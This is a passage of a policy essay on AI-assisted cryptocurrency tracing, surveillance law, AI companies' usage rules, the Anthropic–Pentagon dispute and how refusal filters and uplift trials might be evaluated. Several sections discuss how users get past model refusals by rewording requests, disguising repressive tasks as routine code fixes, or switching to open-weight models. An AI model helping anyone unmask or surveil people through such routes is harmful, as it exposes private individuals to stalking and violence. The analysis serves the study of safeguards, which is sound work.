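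Fast recovery can also help victims of violence. CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company, describes an April kidnapping in Malaysia in which the victim's family reportedly paid a ransom of 3 million USDT, Tether's dollar-backed token. The authorities froze and recovered 2.46 million, or 82%, and arrested three suspects. But a better tracing tool might have helped very little in a British robbery in which the attackers allegedly converted about $24 million into Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency.

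Fraud victims whose cases the police have no time for may gain the most tracing skill from a model but the least power to act on what they find. A victim might trace her savings to an exchange and give the police a usable account of the case, but she can't make the exchange freeze the money. Her trace may also be wrong, and she has a strong motive to believe it.

Journalists can make the same mistake in front of a larger audience. They also depend on the tracing companies they write about. Sandmark's *ICE Handed TRM Labs a $94.7mn Crypto-Tracing Deal Without Competition* (2026) acknowledges that news organisations, including Sandmark, rely on these companies' data. A general model that helped reporters read the ledger themselves would make them somewhat less dependent, though they would still lack the companies' labels.

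### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

The most serious documented harm to people whose holdings become known is physical attack. Robbers and kidnappers target cryptocurrency owners because they can force a victim to transfer a fortune in minutes, with no bank to delay or reverse the payment. CertiK verified 52 such attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. The whole increase came in the first three months, as CertiK counted 17 attacks from April to June in both years.

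France accounted for 33 of the 52. French and private trackers disagree about the total but agree about the direction:

| Who counted attacks in France | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interior minister | 45 | 77 by the end of June |
| Prosecutors | 67 | 47 by April |
| Chainalysis | 19 | 30 by mid-year |
| CertiK | 10 in the first half | 33 in the first half |

The minister's figures come from Bayard (2026), in *Crypto-kidnappings*, and the prosecutors' come from Crowdfund Insider's *French Authorities Indict Offenders in Crypto Wrench Attacks and Targeted Kidnapping Ring* (2026). CertiK and Chainalysis count only publicly known cases, which explains their lower totals. The reason for the 22-case difference between the minister's and the prosecutors' figures for 2025 is less clear. CertiK assigns the minister's 45 cases to the first half of 2025, whereas Bayard reports them for the whole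 year, so the official increase is steeper than in CertiK's comparison.

The losses are harder to count. Chainalysis estimates that attackers stole more than $30 million in violent crypto attacks in the first half of 2026 (The Block, *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, 2026). Its total rises to about $107 million when it includes failed demands and recovered funds. CertiK's $124.1 million is also a broader total of this kind, so headlines that describe it as stolen money overstate what attackers took several times over.

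Stolen and leaked records seem to have helped attackers find victims in France. Prosecutors accuse a tax office employee of selling investors' personal data to criminal networks. Investigators found searches targeting cryptocurrency specialists and investors on her workstation, according to IMI Daily's *French Tax Official Sold Cryptocurrency Investor Data to Criminal Networks*. She has been in custody since June 2025, and these remain allegations. Separately, the tax-reporting company Waltio disclosed in January 2026 that a breach had affected about 50,000 users.

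Chainalysis considers compromised data the most likely driver of the wave of attacks in France, and notes that the attacks accelerated after the Waltio disclosure and publicity about the tax case that month. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alleged theft of the files dates from 2024, and Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that the press had already covered the investigation in July 2025. CertiK adds that it can't tell from its own data how often attackers use information from insiders.

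The attackers' declining success also suggests that they lack excellent information. Only 26% of attempts in 2026 led to a payment, down from 49% in 2025 and 67% in 2024. Chainalysis attributes the decline to a more indiscriminate wave of attacks in France. A criminal can learn from a leaked list that somebody once owned cryptocurrency, but the list may be out of date or lead to the wrong household.

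People on the list can be harmed even when the identification is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that three men in France tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to extract $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son, and gave up after discovering that the son was not a cryptocurrency trader. Relatives and acquaintances were the targets in more than 40% of the French cases that Chainalysis examined. A false identification that a compliance department could check in ten minutes could lead criminals to attack a family.

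CertiK's report does not mention attackers using AI, and the other accounts attribute the targeting to leaks, insiders and victims' own visibility. These attacks therefore show what exposure can lead to, but they can't be counted as harm from AI models. Models could still make matters worse by helping criminals who have no stolen file to find targets, and by helping those who do have one to judge which people in it are worth attacking. The second kind of help could reverse the fall in attackers' success even if models never identified a new owner.

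Dana's former partner would not appear in any of these figures. The trackers count violence and extortion for cryptocurrency, and he may only want to know whether she is seeing a therapist or can afford to move away. This kind of abuse involves no ransom demand to count, so its absence from the statistics doesn't show that it is rare.

### Donors and protesters

States have already used financial records against political opponents, mostly without having to trace anything. Russian prosecutors have charged dozens of people with financing extremism for making small card donations to Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation after a court banned it in 2021. The donors' own banks had their names on file. In December 2019, Hong Kong police used anti-money-laundering law to freeze about HK$70 million held by Spark Alliance, which paid the legal costs of arrested protesters. Chan's imagined agent,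 which would combine customer files, blockchain analysis and rapid freezing, would work equally well in a case like Spark Alliance's.

Democracies have taken related steps. During the 2022 protests against pandemic rules, Canada's government ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in blockades, without requiring a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The police said they had given banks the names of people they suspected of illegal acts, not lists of donors. In January 2024, a federal judge found that the freezing order had breached the protection against unreasonable search, partly because it set no objective standard for deciding whose account to freeze.

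Hackers also exposed donors to the Canadian protests by breaking into the fundraising site GiveSendGo and leaking their names and the amounts they gave. An Ottawa café owner who had given C$250 closed her shop after receiving threats. Strangers could act on the leaked list without any state involvement.

According to a Republican-led US House subcommittee, Bank of America gave the FBI, without any legal demand, a list of customers who had used their cards in the Washington area around the time of the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The list would have included rioters, hotel guests, commuters and peaceful protesters. An FBI official testified that he acted to withdraw the resulting leads because they contained no allegation of a federal crime.

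AI played no reported part in any of these cases. Each government had a short list of suspects or a bank that could search its own records, and the hackers' list already had names on it. But the cases show that small lawful payments can reveal a person's politics and that others will act on the information. An AI agent would matter more where donors use a public ledger and no bank holds a list of them. It could also matter where a government has the records of millions of people and not enough staff to read them.

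### The US immigration agency's contract

In July 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency with wide surveillance powers, bought AI-assisted tracing from TRM Labs. It awarded the company a one-year contract without competition. The procurement database HigherGov lists the contract's value as $94,655,840 and its purpose as analytical support for a cybercrime centre. Sandmark calculates that ICE had spent $9.3 million with TRM over the previous four years, less than a tenth of the new sum.

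The Block's *Chainalysis accuses ICE of unfairly steering $95 million blockchain contract to TRM* (2026) gives the fullest account of what ICE wanted. In May, ICE sent companies 18 questions, including whether their investigative platform used AI for "agentic data retrieval and entity resolution". Entity resolution means working out which records refer to the same person or organisation. ICE also asked whether they had a database of more than a million scam reports and whether they worked with stablecoin issuers to freeze money.

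Another question was about software that would automatically alert exchanges when flagged funds moved, so that they could voluntarily hold the money without "per-event human coordination". This could save victims a lot of money, because a scammer can empty an account long before a detective finds the right person to call. It could also lock innocent people out of their money.

Suppose such a system screens 10 million wallets, of which 10,000 belong to scammers. If it flags 90% of the scammers' wallets and only 0.1% of the rest, it flags 9,000 wallets that belong to scammers and 9,990 that belong to innocent people. These figures are invented, but they show why somebody should check a label before an exchange acts on it.

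According to a later document, ICE needed to fight scams, cybercrime and sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims. The agency wanted real-time screening of scammers' wallets and AI to sort victims' complaints. The published requirements don't mention finding immigrants or watching protesters.

Suspicion of the agency comes mainly from its record. L33tz and Baydakova recall that in 2023 Senator Ron Wyden called for an investigation into Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that the new contract supports, for obtaining millions of records of money transfers over $500. Wyden called this "mass surveillance". Many people who send such transfers are immigrants supporting their families. A tool that identifies people in a scam case could also identify people in a list of remittances. How it is used depends on rules and oversight, which the published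 requirements don't describe.

Chainalysis challenged the award on grounds of competition rather than privacy. It says ICE gave rivals three days and a single page to show they could do the work, then judged Chainalysis against requirements that appeared in the earlier questions but not in the later document. It also argues that some of those requirements closely matched TRM's products. Chainalysis concedes that it did not offer the automatic alerts ICE had described, but says its approach of involving police first could work better.

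The company first protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. It withdrew the protest on 21 July (GAO, *Chainalysis Government Solutions, LLC (192126VHQ4CCC00XX)*, 2026) and sued in the Court of Federal Claims six days later. It wants the court to stop the contract and order an open competition. TRM has joined the case to defend the award. As of 1 September, the court had not ruled on the merits and had scheduled oral argument for the next day (Kimery, *ICE’s $94.7M blockchain surveillance deal challenged*, 2026).

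A victory for Chainalysis might change which company supplies the tools. It would not decide whose payments ICE may examine with them.

### Investigation and surveillance in US law

An investigation usually starts with a reason to suspect somebody. In the Gratkowski case, for example, agents began with a child-abuse website and asked an exchange who had paid it. Mass surveillance instead searches everyone's records for suspicious activity.

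Many lawful searches fall in between. The US tax authorities at first demanded records on all of Coinbase's US customers from 2013 to 2015. They pointed out that only 800 to 900 taxpayers a year had reported bitcoin gains electronically, far fewer than the number of Coinbase customers. They later narrowed the demand to accounts with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction in a year, which left 14,355. US law lets a court approve such a summons if there is a reasonable basis for believing that an identifiable group may have broken tax law, so the government didn't have to suspect any particular account holder.

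The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does little to stop the government from obtaining Americans' bank records, because of the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers who give information to a bank take the risk that the bank will pass it to the government. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that often gives bank customers notice and a chance to object when federal agencies seek their records, though it has many exceptions.

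The Supreme Court made an exception to the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations, even though a phone company holds the records. Privacy advocates hoped that courts would extend the same protection to cryptocurrency.

Two appeals courts have found no protected privacy interest in cryptocurrency exchange records. In 2020, the Fifth Circuit found none in either the public bitcoin ledger or Coinbase's records. It reasoned that a phone reports its location without its owner doing anything, whereas a bitcoin payment requires a deliberate act, and that bitcoin is not a pervasive part of daily life. The First Circuit treated exchange records in much the same way in a 2024 decision on a tax summons, although it accepted that a single identified address can reveal a lot.

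The reasoning about phones in *Carpenter* supports privacy more strongly than either court allowed. The majority was troubled that phone tracking was "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods. Before phone tracking, the cost of following a suspect around the clock had kept police from doing it to many people. Lermen and colleagues make essentially the same argument about anonymity online. If courts applied it to payments, cheaper analysis could strengthen people's claim to privacy even in records that have not changed.

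Political donors can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors, calling the demand a "dragnet" because the state used the information in only a small number of cases. These rulings limit what a government can compel people to disclose, so they offer less help to somebody who donated on a public ledger, which the government can already read.

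### European rules

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and to collect no more than their purpose requires. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. As models make identification faster and less expensive, more blockchain addresses could count as personal data, even when held by a company with no customer files.

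The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it might do little to stop Dana's former partner from looking. The exemption probably wouldn't cover publishing what he found, and stalking or harassment laws might also apply.

A separate directive covers the police and requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims, witnesses and other people in their records. It also forbids decisions with seriously adverse effects based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. An automatic freeze at a police force's request would have to meet those conditions.

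Anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, require banks and exchanges to identify all their customers, monitor their transactions and keep the records for years. The EU's top court has repeatedly ruled against the general and indiscriminate retention of phone and internet data for fighting ordinary crime, but EU law requires something quite close to it for payments.

EU rules are adding to these records. A tax directive known as DAC8, which took effect in January 2026, makes cryptocurrency companies report their customers' transactions so that tax authorities can share them across the EU. Olejnik notes that another directive will make it possible to identify the holders of cryptocurrency accounts. From July 2027, exchanges in the EU will no longer be allowed to offer anonymous accounts. There are good reasons for these rules, since tax evasion and money laundering are hard to detect without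 records. But the case at the French tax office shows the risk of giving thousands of employees access to them. CertiK, which sells security services, sensibly recommends that authorities log access, investigate unusual searches and harden the databases.

EU law sometimes grants access to some groups and not others. In 2022, the same court struck down a rule that had opened registers of companies' true owners to the general public. Lawmakers then gave journalists and anti-corruption organisations a presumed right to consult the registers. An AI model can't give a reporter an answer while withholding it from a blackmailer unless the company running the model can tell them apart.

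### When a lawful search covers everyone

An agency can obey all these rules and still watch a whole population, because most of them govern how it obtains a record much more than how many records it may then examine. It can read the public ledger without a warrant, buy data from brokers, and receive reports of suspicious payments from banks, which must look for them. US financial institutions file more than four million such reports a year.

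Until now, a shortage of staff has limited what agencies could do with this material. A manual investigation takes 45 minutes, according to MoonPay's testimonial, so one analyst working 1,600 hours a year could complete about 2,100. Lermen and colleagues paid $4 each for their most expensive profiles. At that price, ICE's $94.7 million would cover more than 23 million attempts, about one for every 14 people in the United States. Doing that many by hand would take about 11,000 analysts a full year. ICE spent the money on something else, and many of the attempts would fail or lead to the wrong person. But an agency whose budget once limited it to people it had some reason to investigate might now be able to investigate others too.

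Torpey argues that conventional banks now offer more privacy than cryptocurrency, since outsiders need legal powers to see a bank's files. This is true for strangers but less so for the state, which can compel a bank to hand over its files and can also read the cryptocurrency's ledger.

We therefore can't judge whether a programme amounts to mass surveillance only by whether each step was lawful. The term is at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the US military. More useful criteria are how many people an agency examined for every one it had reason to suspect, how long it kept records on the rest, and whether a court or an auditor could check its work. A subpoena for the customers who paid one criminal website does well on these criteria, but an AI agent that continuously reads every transfer over $500 does badly, even if it catches some thieves.

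## Can an AI company tell an investigator from an abuser?

An AI company that receives a question about an address sees the question, the account that sent it and any explanation the user gives. Dana's former partner can claim to be a fraud victim, while a real victim may explain nothing and a detective may have good reasons not to discuss a case.

A company can rarely tell an investigator from an abuser from one message. It can judge better if it knows that an account belongs to a police force, or if it sees one account ask about a thousand people. It can also consider what the user wants, since an investigator may need only the name of the exchange that received the money, while a robber needs the name of a private person. All these signals are sometimes wrong, and acting on them can obstruct legitimate work. Measuring uplift helps a company decide whether restrictions are worthwhile, because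 restricting a model that adds nothing to existing tools would hinder investigators without protecting anyone.

### The companies' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict the use of their models to track people. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is two years old.

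| Company | Tracking and identifying people | Police use | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No unmasking of anonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and no tracking without consent | No monitoring in police investigations, and no help in deciding whom to investigate or arrest | Screening that people have agreed to, journalism, legal research, tailored government contracts |
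| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling of private or sensitive information without the person's authorisation | Only after OpenAI reviews and approves it | Case-by-case permission for particular partners |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No separate rule | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, and uses whose substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |

Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on the user's purpose. It forbids Dana's former partner from using Claude to expose her, and it probably allows a fraud victim to identify a thief. The policy exempts screening that people have agreed to, such as anti-money-laundering checks on a financial account, so the exemption covers the exchange where Dana is a customer. It fits tracing less well, because a thief hasn't agreed to be screened. The policy also forbids tracking people's property without their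 consent, and it is unclear whether following stolen coins counts as tracking. A detective who connected Claude to a tracing company's database might therefore break the general policy unless the police force had a contract that allowed it.

OpenAI's rule raises a different difficulty because the fact that Dana paid a therapist is sensitive, even though the payment is on a public ledger and so isn't private in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in finance or policing. That seems to rule out the kind of freeze the US immigration agency asked vendors about, in which no human coordinates each case.

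Honest users can follow these rules, but the rules don't help a company recognise dishonest users. Anthropic lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but names no equivalent for financial investigators.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the US military refused to accept one of these limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic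 refused on the 26th.

President Trump then told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

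The Pentagon held that it should be able to use Claude for any legal purpose without Anthropic adding its own restrictions. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a statement quoted in a news report that techyes reposted, Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

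Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether the law sets enough of a limit. US law barely limits how many records an agency may examine, so a contract that permits every lawful use could let an agent go through everybody's payments. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that if the law is too weak, Congress should change it, since nobody elected Anthropic. But Congress has not done so, and until it does, supplying the model without limits is also a decision about surveillance.

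Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the case is in two courts because the government made two designations under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

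On 25 September the appeals court for the District of Columbia voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not, under the law, the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. Hegseth welcomed the ruling with the words "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic disagreed and noted that another court had found the parallel designation unlawful.

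Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The judges are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier on these grounds, so the case will not settle whether the supplier's limit on surveillance is a good one.

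OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it says rules out mass domestic surveillance and has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the contract without facing the problem that had ended Anthropic's talks. After protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first version "opportunistic and sloppy" and published additional wording. Under that wording, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The digital rights group EFF argues that tying the promise to applicable laws makes it weak. The word "intentionally" also leaves a loophole, since an agency could analyse a large set of payments for some other purpose and examine Americans' spending in the process.

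OpenAI has since published principles for its national security work that define mass domestic surveillance more fully. They exclude "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", as well as retaliation against people for exercising their rights. The rule against retaliation would protect political donors. The rule on monitoring is easier to satisfy, because an agency could read every payment in the country and still be authorised by statute and constrained by a few rules. A limit on how many people an agency may examine for each person it suspects would be harder to get around.

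### What existing tests measure

Published tests of surveillance mostly measure whether a model agrees to help. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 harmful requests, 98 of them about surveillance, and used automated judges to count how often each model complied. By one judge's count, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the surveillance requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 10% and GPT-4o with 16%. Five open-weight models complied with between 22% and 36%. Those five were small, so the gap may reflect size and training as much as openness. Developers have since replaced all eight models.

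A bigger limitation is that Pandey and colleagues left out requests that could be either innocent or malicious, to make scoring less ambiguous. That is reasonable for their purpose, but "Who owns this address?" is such a request. A model could score perfectly on the benchmark and still answer Dana's former partner, or refuse every fraud victim.

Hall's test comes closer to the ambiguous cases. In March 2026 Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request at the easiest level, where the user asks directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

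At the hardest level, the user asks for a routine change to a program whose code makes its repressive purpose fairly obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents, but Hall calls this very rare. Other language models scored the responses, and Hall has not yet checked a sample against human raters. The difference between the easiest and hardest levels is probably too large for moderate scoring errors to remove.

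Much professional tracing consists of this kind of work. If an agency wanted to watch everyone's payments, its engineers could ask a model to speed up a database query, and then to fix one that had stopped working, without needing to ask it to monitor the payments.

A model that refuses more requests can still provide more uplift. Suppose that novices can identify 20% of a set of wallet owners with existing tools. One model agrees to every request, but novices who use it still identify only 20%. Another refuses nine out of ten direct requests, but novices who learn to rephrase their questions identify 50%. A refusal test would rate the first model as far more dangerous, although it provides no uplift and the second provides 30 percentage points.

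The companies do measure uplift, but for other dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities to look for in their most capable models. Between them, the 2025 versions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. None listed surveillance or deanonymization. The code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025 doesn't list them either. The four risks it names for companies to assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the code also have to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company that put surveillance in that category would have to evaluate it, but the code doesn't specifically require an uplift trial or a refusal test.

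### Home addresses

AI companies differ widely even on a simpler request, finding someone's home address. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré describes how Futurism reporters entered the names of 33 private people into the free version of Grok. It gave a correct, current home address for ten and a former address for seven. In a dozen cases it returned somebody else's details, which could send a stalker to the wrong person's home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

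This is good evidence that Grok would give out addresses, but it doesn't measure uplift. Some of the addresses came from data brokers, which sell them to anyone for a few dollars or less, and the reporters did not time a person searching the brokers' sites by hand.

In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) responded to the Grok story on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Sherman wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving out people's home addresses or telling users how to find them elsewhere. Sherman also criticizes AI companies for lobbying for the right to scrape public records, which helps data brokers too, and doubts that the companies will give this up.

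In a short test, Sherman also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone, and all four declined. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named people-search websites. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, then named ten sites when Sherman asked for them. Sherman thinks the extra question matters because it makes the search slightly harder, but acknowledges that a search engine would find the same sites.

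The first demand applies well to wallets, because a chatbot that won't name the private owner of an address withholds the most dangerous part of the answer. The second is harder to defend. A fraud victim needs somebody to explain what a free blockchain viewer is, and withholding that explanation from everyone would barely slow down a stalker, who can find it with a search engine.

### A filter and 10,000 requests

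Suppose, using invented figures, that a company receives 10,000 requests to identify the owners of addresses and that 2% of the requests are abusive. Its filter blocks 80% of the abusive requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The filter blocks about three legitimate requests for every abusive one, even though it allows 95% of legitimate requests. To block fewer legitimate requests than abusive ones, it would have to block less than about 1.6% of the legitimate requests. If only 0.2% of requests were abusive, as might be true of police accounts, the same filter would block 16 abusive requests and 499 legitimate ones out of every 10,000 requests.

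The company might still want the filter, because a person may lose much more if robbers learn where their money is than a victim loses in time by getting no answer. On these figures, the filter is worthwhile if preventing one abusive identification matters more than wrongly blocking about three requests. But if half the blocked abusers get the same answer from another tool, the filter prevents only 80 identifications, and preventing each one would have to matter more than wrongly blocking about six requests.

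Abusers can also reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of being caught, an abuser who tried three times would get through at least once 49% of the time, because 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. About 98 of the 200 abusers would then succeed, compared with 40 if each tried only once. A filter that uses earlier attempts from the same account would do better.

The company could ask the 650 flagged users to show who they are and why they are asking before it decides whether to answer. If 90% of the legitimate users and 5% of the abusers passed this check, 441 of the 490 legitimate users would get answers, and only eight more abusers would. The 49 legitimate users who failed would probably include many victims and freelance journalists, who have no badge to show or employer to vouch for them.

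### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Abuse it stops | Legitimate work it costs | Effect of open-weight models and commercial tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Casual attempts to expose one person | Requests that the filter misjudges | Abusers can switch to an open-weight model, and licensed investigators to a commercial tool |
| Verified access | Strangers using the strongest features | Cases pursued by people without credentials | Open-weight models check nobody, but tracing companies already choose their customers |
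| Logs and audits | Misuse by approved staff | Staff time, and some confidentiality | A model on a private computer sends the AI company no log, but a tracing database can still record searches |
| Contract limits | Harmful uses that the law permits | Investigations close to the line, or the whole contract | A customer can choose a supplier with looser terms |
| Account monitoring | Repeated or organised misuse | Privacy for every user | The AI company can't see use on private computers |
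| Limits on bulk queries | Exposure of many people at once | Large-scale screening by banks and exchanges | Whoever holds the data can enforce a limit whichever model a searcher uses |

Of these measures, only refusals can, without asking every user for credentials, stop Dana's former partner before he gets an answer. Lermen and colleagues object that each request can look harmless. That is a strong objection to relying on refusals against a capable adversary, but a weaker one if the person just types Dana's name into a chatbot and gives up when it declines.

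A narrower refusal would hinder investigators less. A model could follow stolen coins to an exchange and explain the trail without naming a private person. Police could then subpoena the exchange, and a victim could give police the trail. Journalists would be hindered more because they have no subpoena power. The model would also have to refuse the reverse request, in which a user gives Dana's name and asks which address is hers.

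Broad restrictions can hinder police work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relays a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's policy. Companies could give verified agencies access, and Anthropic's existing programmes show that a company can run such a scheme. But a credential shows only who employs the user, so an employee could still search for improper reasons. For example, the French tax employee accused of selling investors' data had legitimate access to it.

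Logs address that problem, although usually after the harm. An auditor who reads a random 1% of an agency's searches has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of an officer's 100 improper searches, but only a 1% chance of seeing an officer's single search for a former wife. An agency would do better to require a case number for every search and examine the searches that don't match a case. The volume of searches is also a problem. OpenAI writes that oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams use "paper-era methods" to review systems that work at machine speed, and proposes giving the overseers AI as well.

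A contract can forbid uses that the law allows, and an audit for legality would not catch breaches of those terms. But enforcing the contract requires somebody to see what the customer is doing, and OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have a limited view of the most sensitive government work. It may then learn about a breach only from news reports. Contract limits therefore need an outside auditor with access to the logs. Otherwise, they depend largely on the customer's honesty.

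OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had sought help with planning surveillance and profiling critics. The case shows that monitoring can detect organised misuse, but not how much it misses. Total bans are even less informative, because they cover violations of every kind. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 on that basis. Monitoring meant to protect people's privacy also requires the company to analyse its customers' conversations, which is a serious problem for a journalist protecting a source.

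Limits on bulk queries work best against the danger that concerns Lermen and colleagues most. They suggest that platforms restrict automated access to users' posts, detect scraping and limit bulk exports. If each account could look up 20 people a day, one account would take 500 days to look up 10,000. Somebody with 100 accounts could do it in five, so platforms would need monitoring as well as the limit. The limit would not protect Dana, because her former partner has only one person to look up. Nobody could put such a limit on the public ledger, either.

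### How trial results should change the choice

The best combination depends on who gains from a model and what other resources they have. The following results are invented examples of what an uplift trial with novices, experts and specialist tools could find.

| Result | Remedy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general model raises novices' success from 20% to 50%, and open-weight models add little | Refusing to name private people, with verified access for investigators | AI companies control most of the added risk |
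| A general model raises novices' success from 20% to 25%, but from 40% to 65% if they also have a specialist tool | Customer checks, logs and contract limits at the tracing companies | The gain goes mainly to people who can search the private database |
| Experts succeed as often as before but finish ten times as many cases | Bulk limits and account monitoring | The number of victims can grow without any gain in skill |
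| Open-weight models help novices nearly as much as the best closed ones | Better protection of customer files and warnings to wallet owners | Abusers can avoid the AI companies' safeguards |
| Nobody gains | Ordinary monitoring, and another trial when models improve | Further restrictions would have a cost and no clear benefit |

In the first case, leaving the model unrestricted because investigators like it would be hard to justify, since most investigators could keep their access by proving who they are. A broad refusal policy would be an equally poor choice in the second case, because it would hinder a newly recruited police officer with a licence far more than it would hinder a stranger.

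A trial could also test the safeguards. One group of novices would use the model with its safeguards on, and another would use it with them off. If 42% succeeded with the safeguards on and 50% with them off, compared with 20% using existing tools, the safeguards would be removing eight of the 30 percentage points of uplift. A refusal benchmark could overstate the safeguards' effect if they blocked blunt requests but let reworded ones through. The evaluator should also give investigators both versions to measure how much legitimate work the safeguards prevent.

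The trial should also include an open-weight model. Suppose novices succeed 45% of the time with the best open-weight model and 50% with a company's model without safeguards. Perfect refusals would then lower the success rate of an abuser who was willing to switch models by only five percentage points. They could still protect Dana if her former partner gave up after the first refusal. An evaluator could measure how often people give up by letting participants use any tool and counting how many look for another when the first model refuses.
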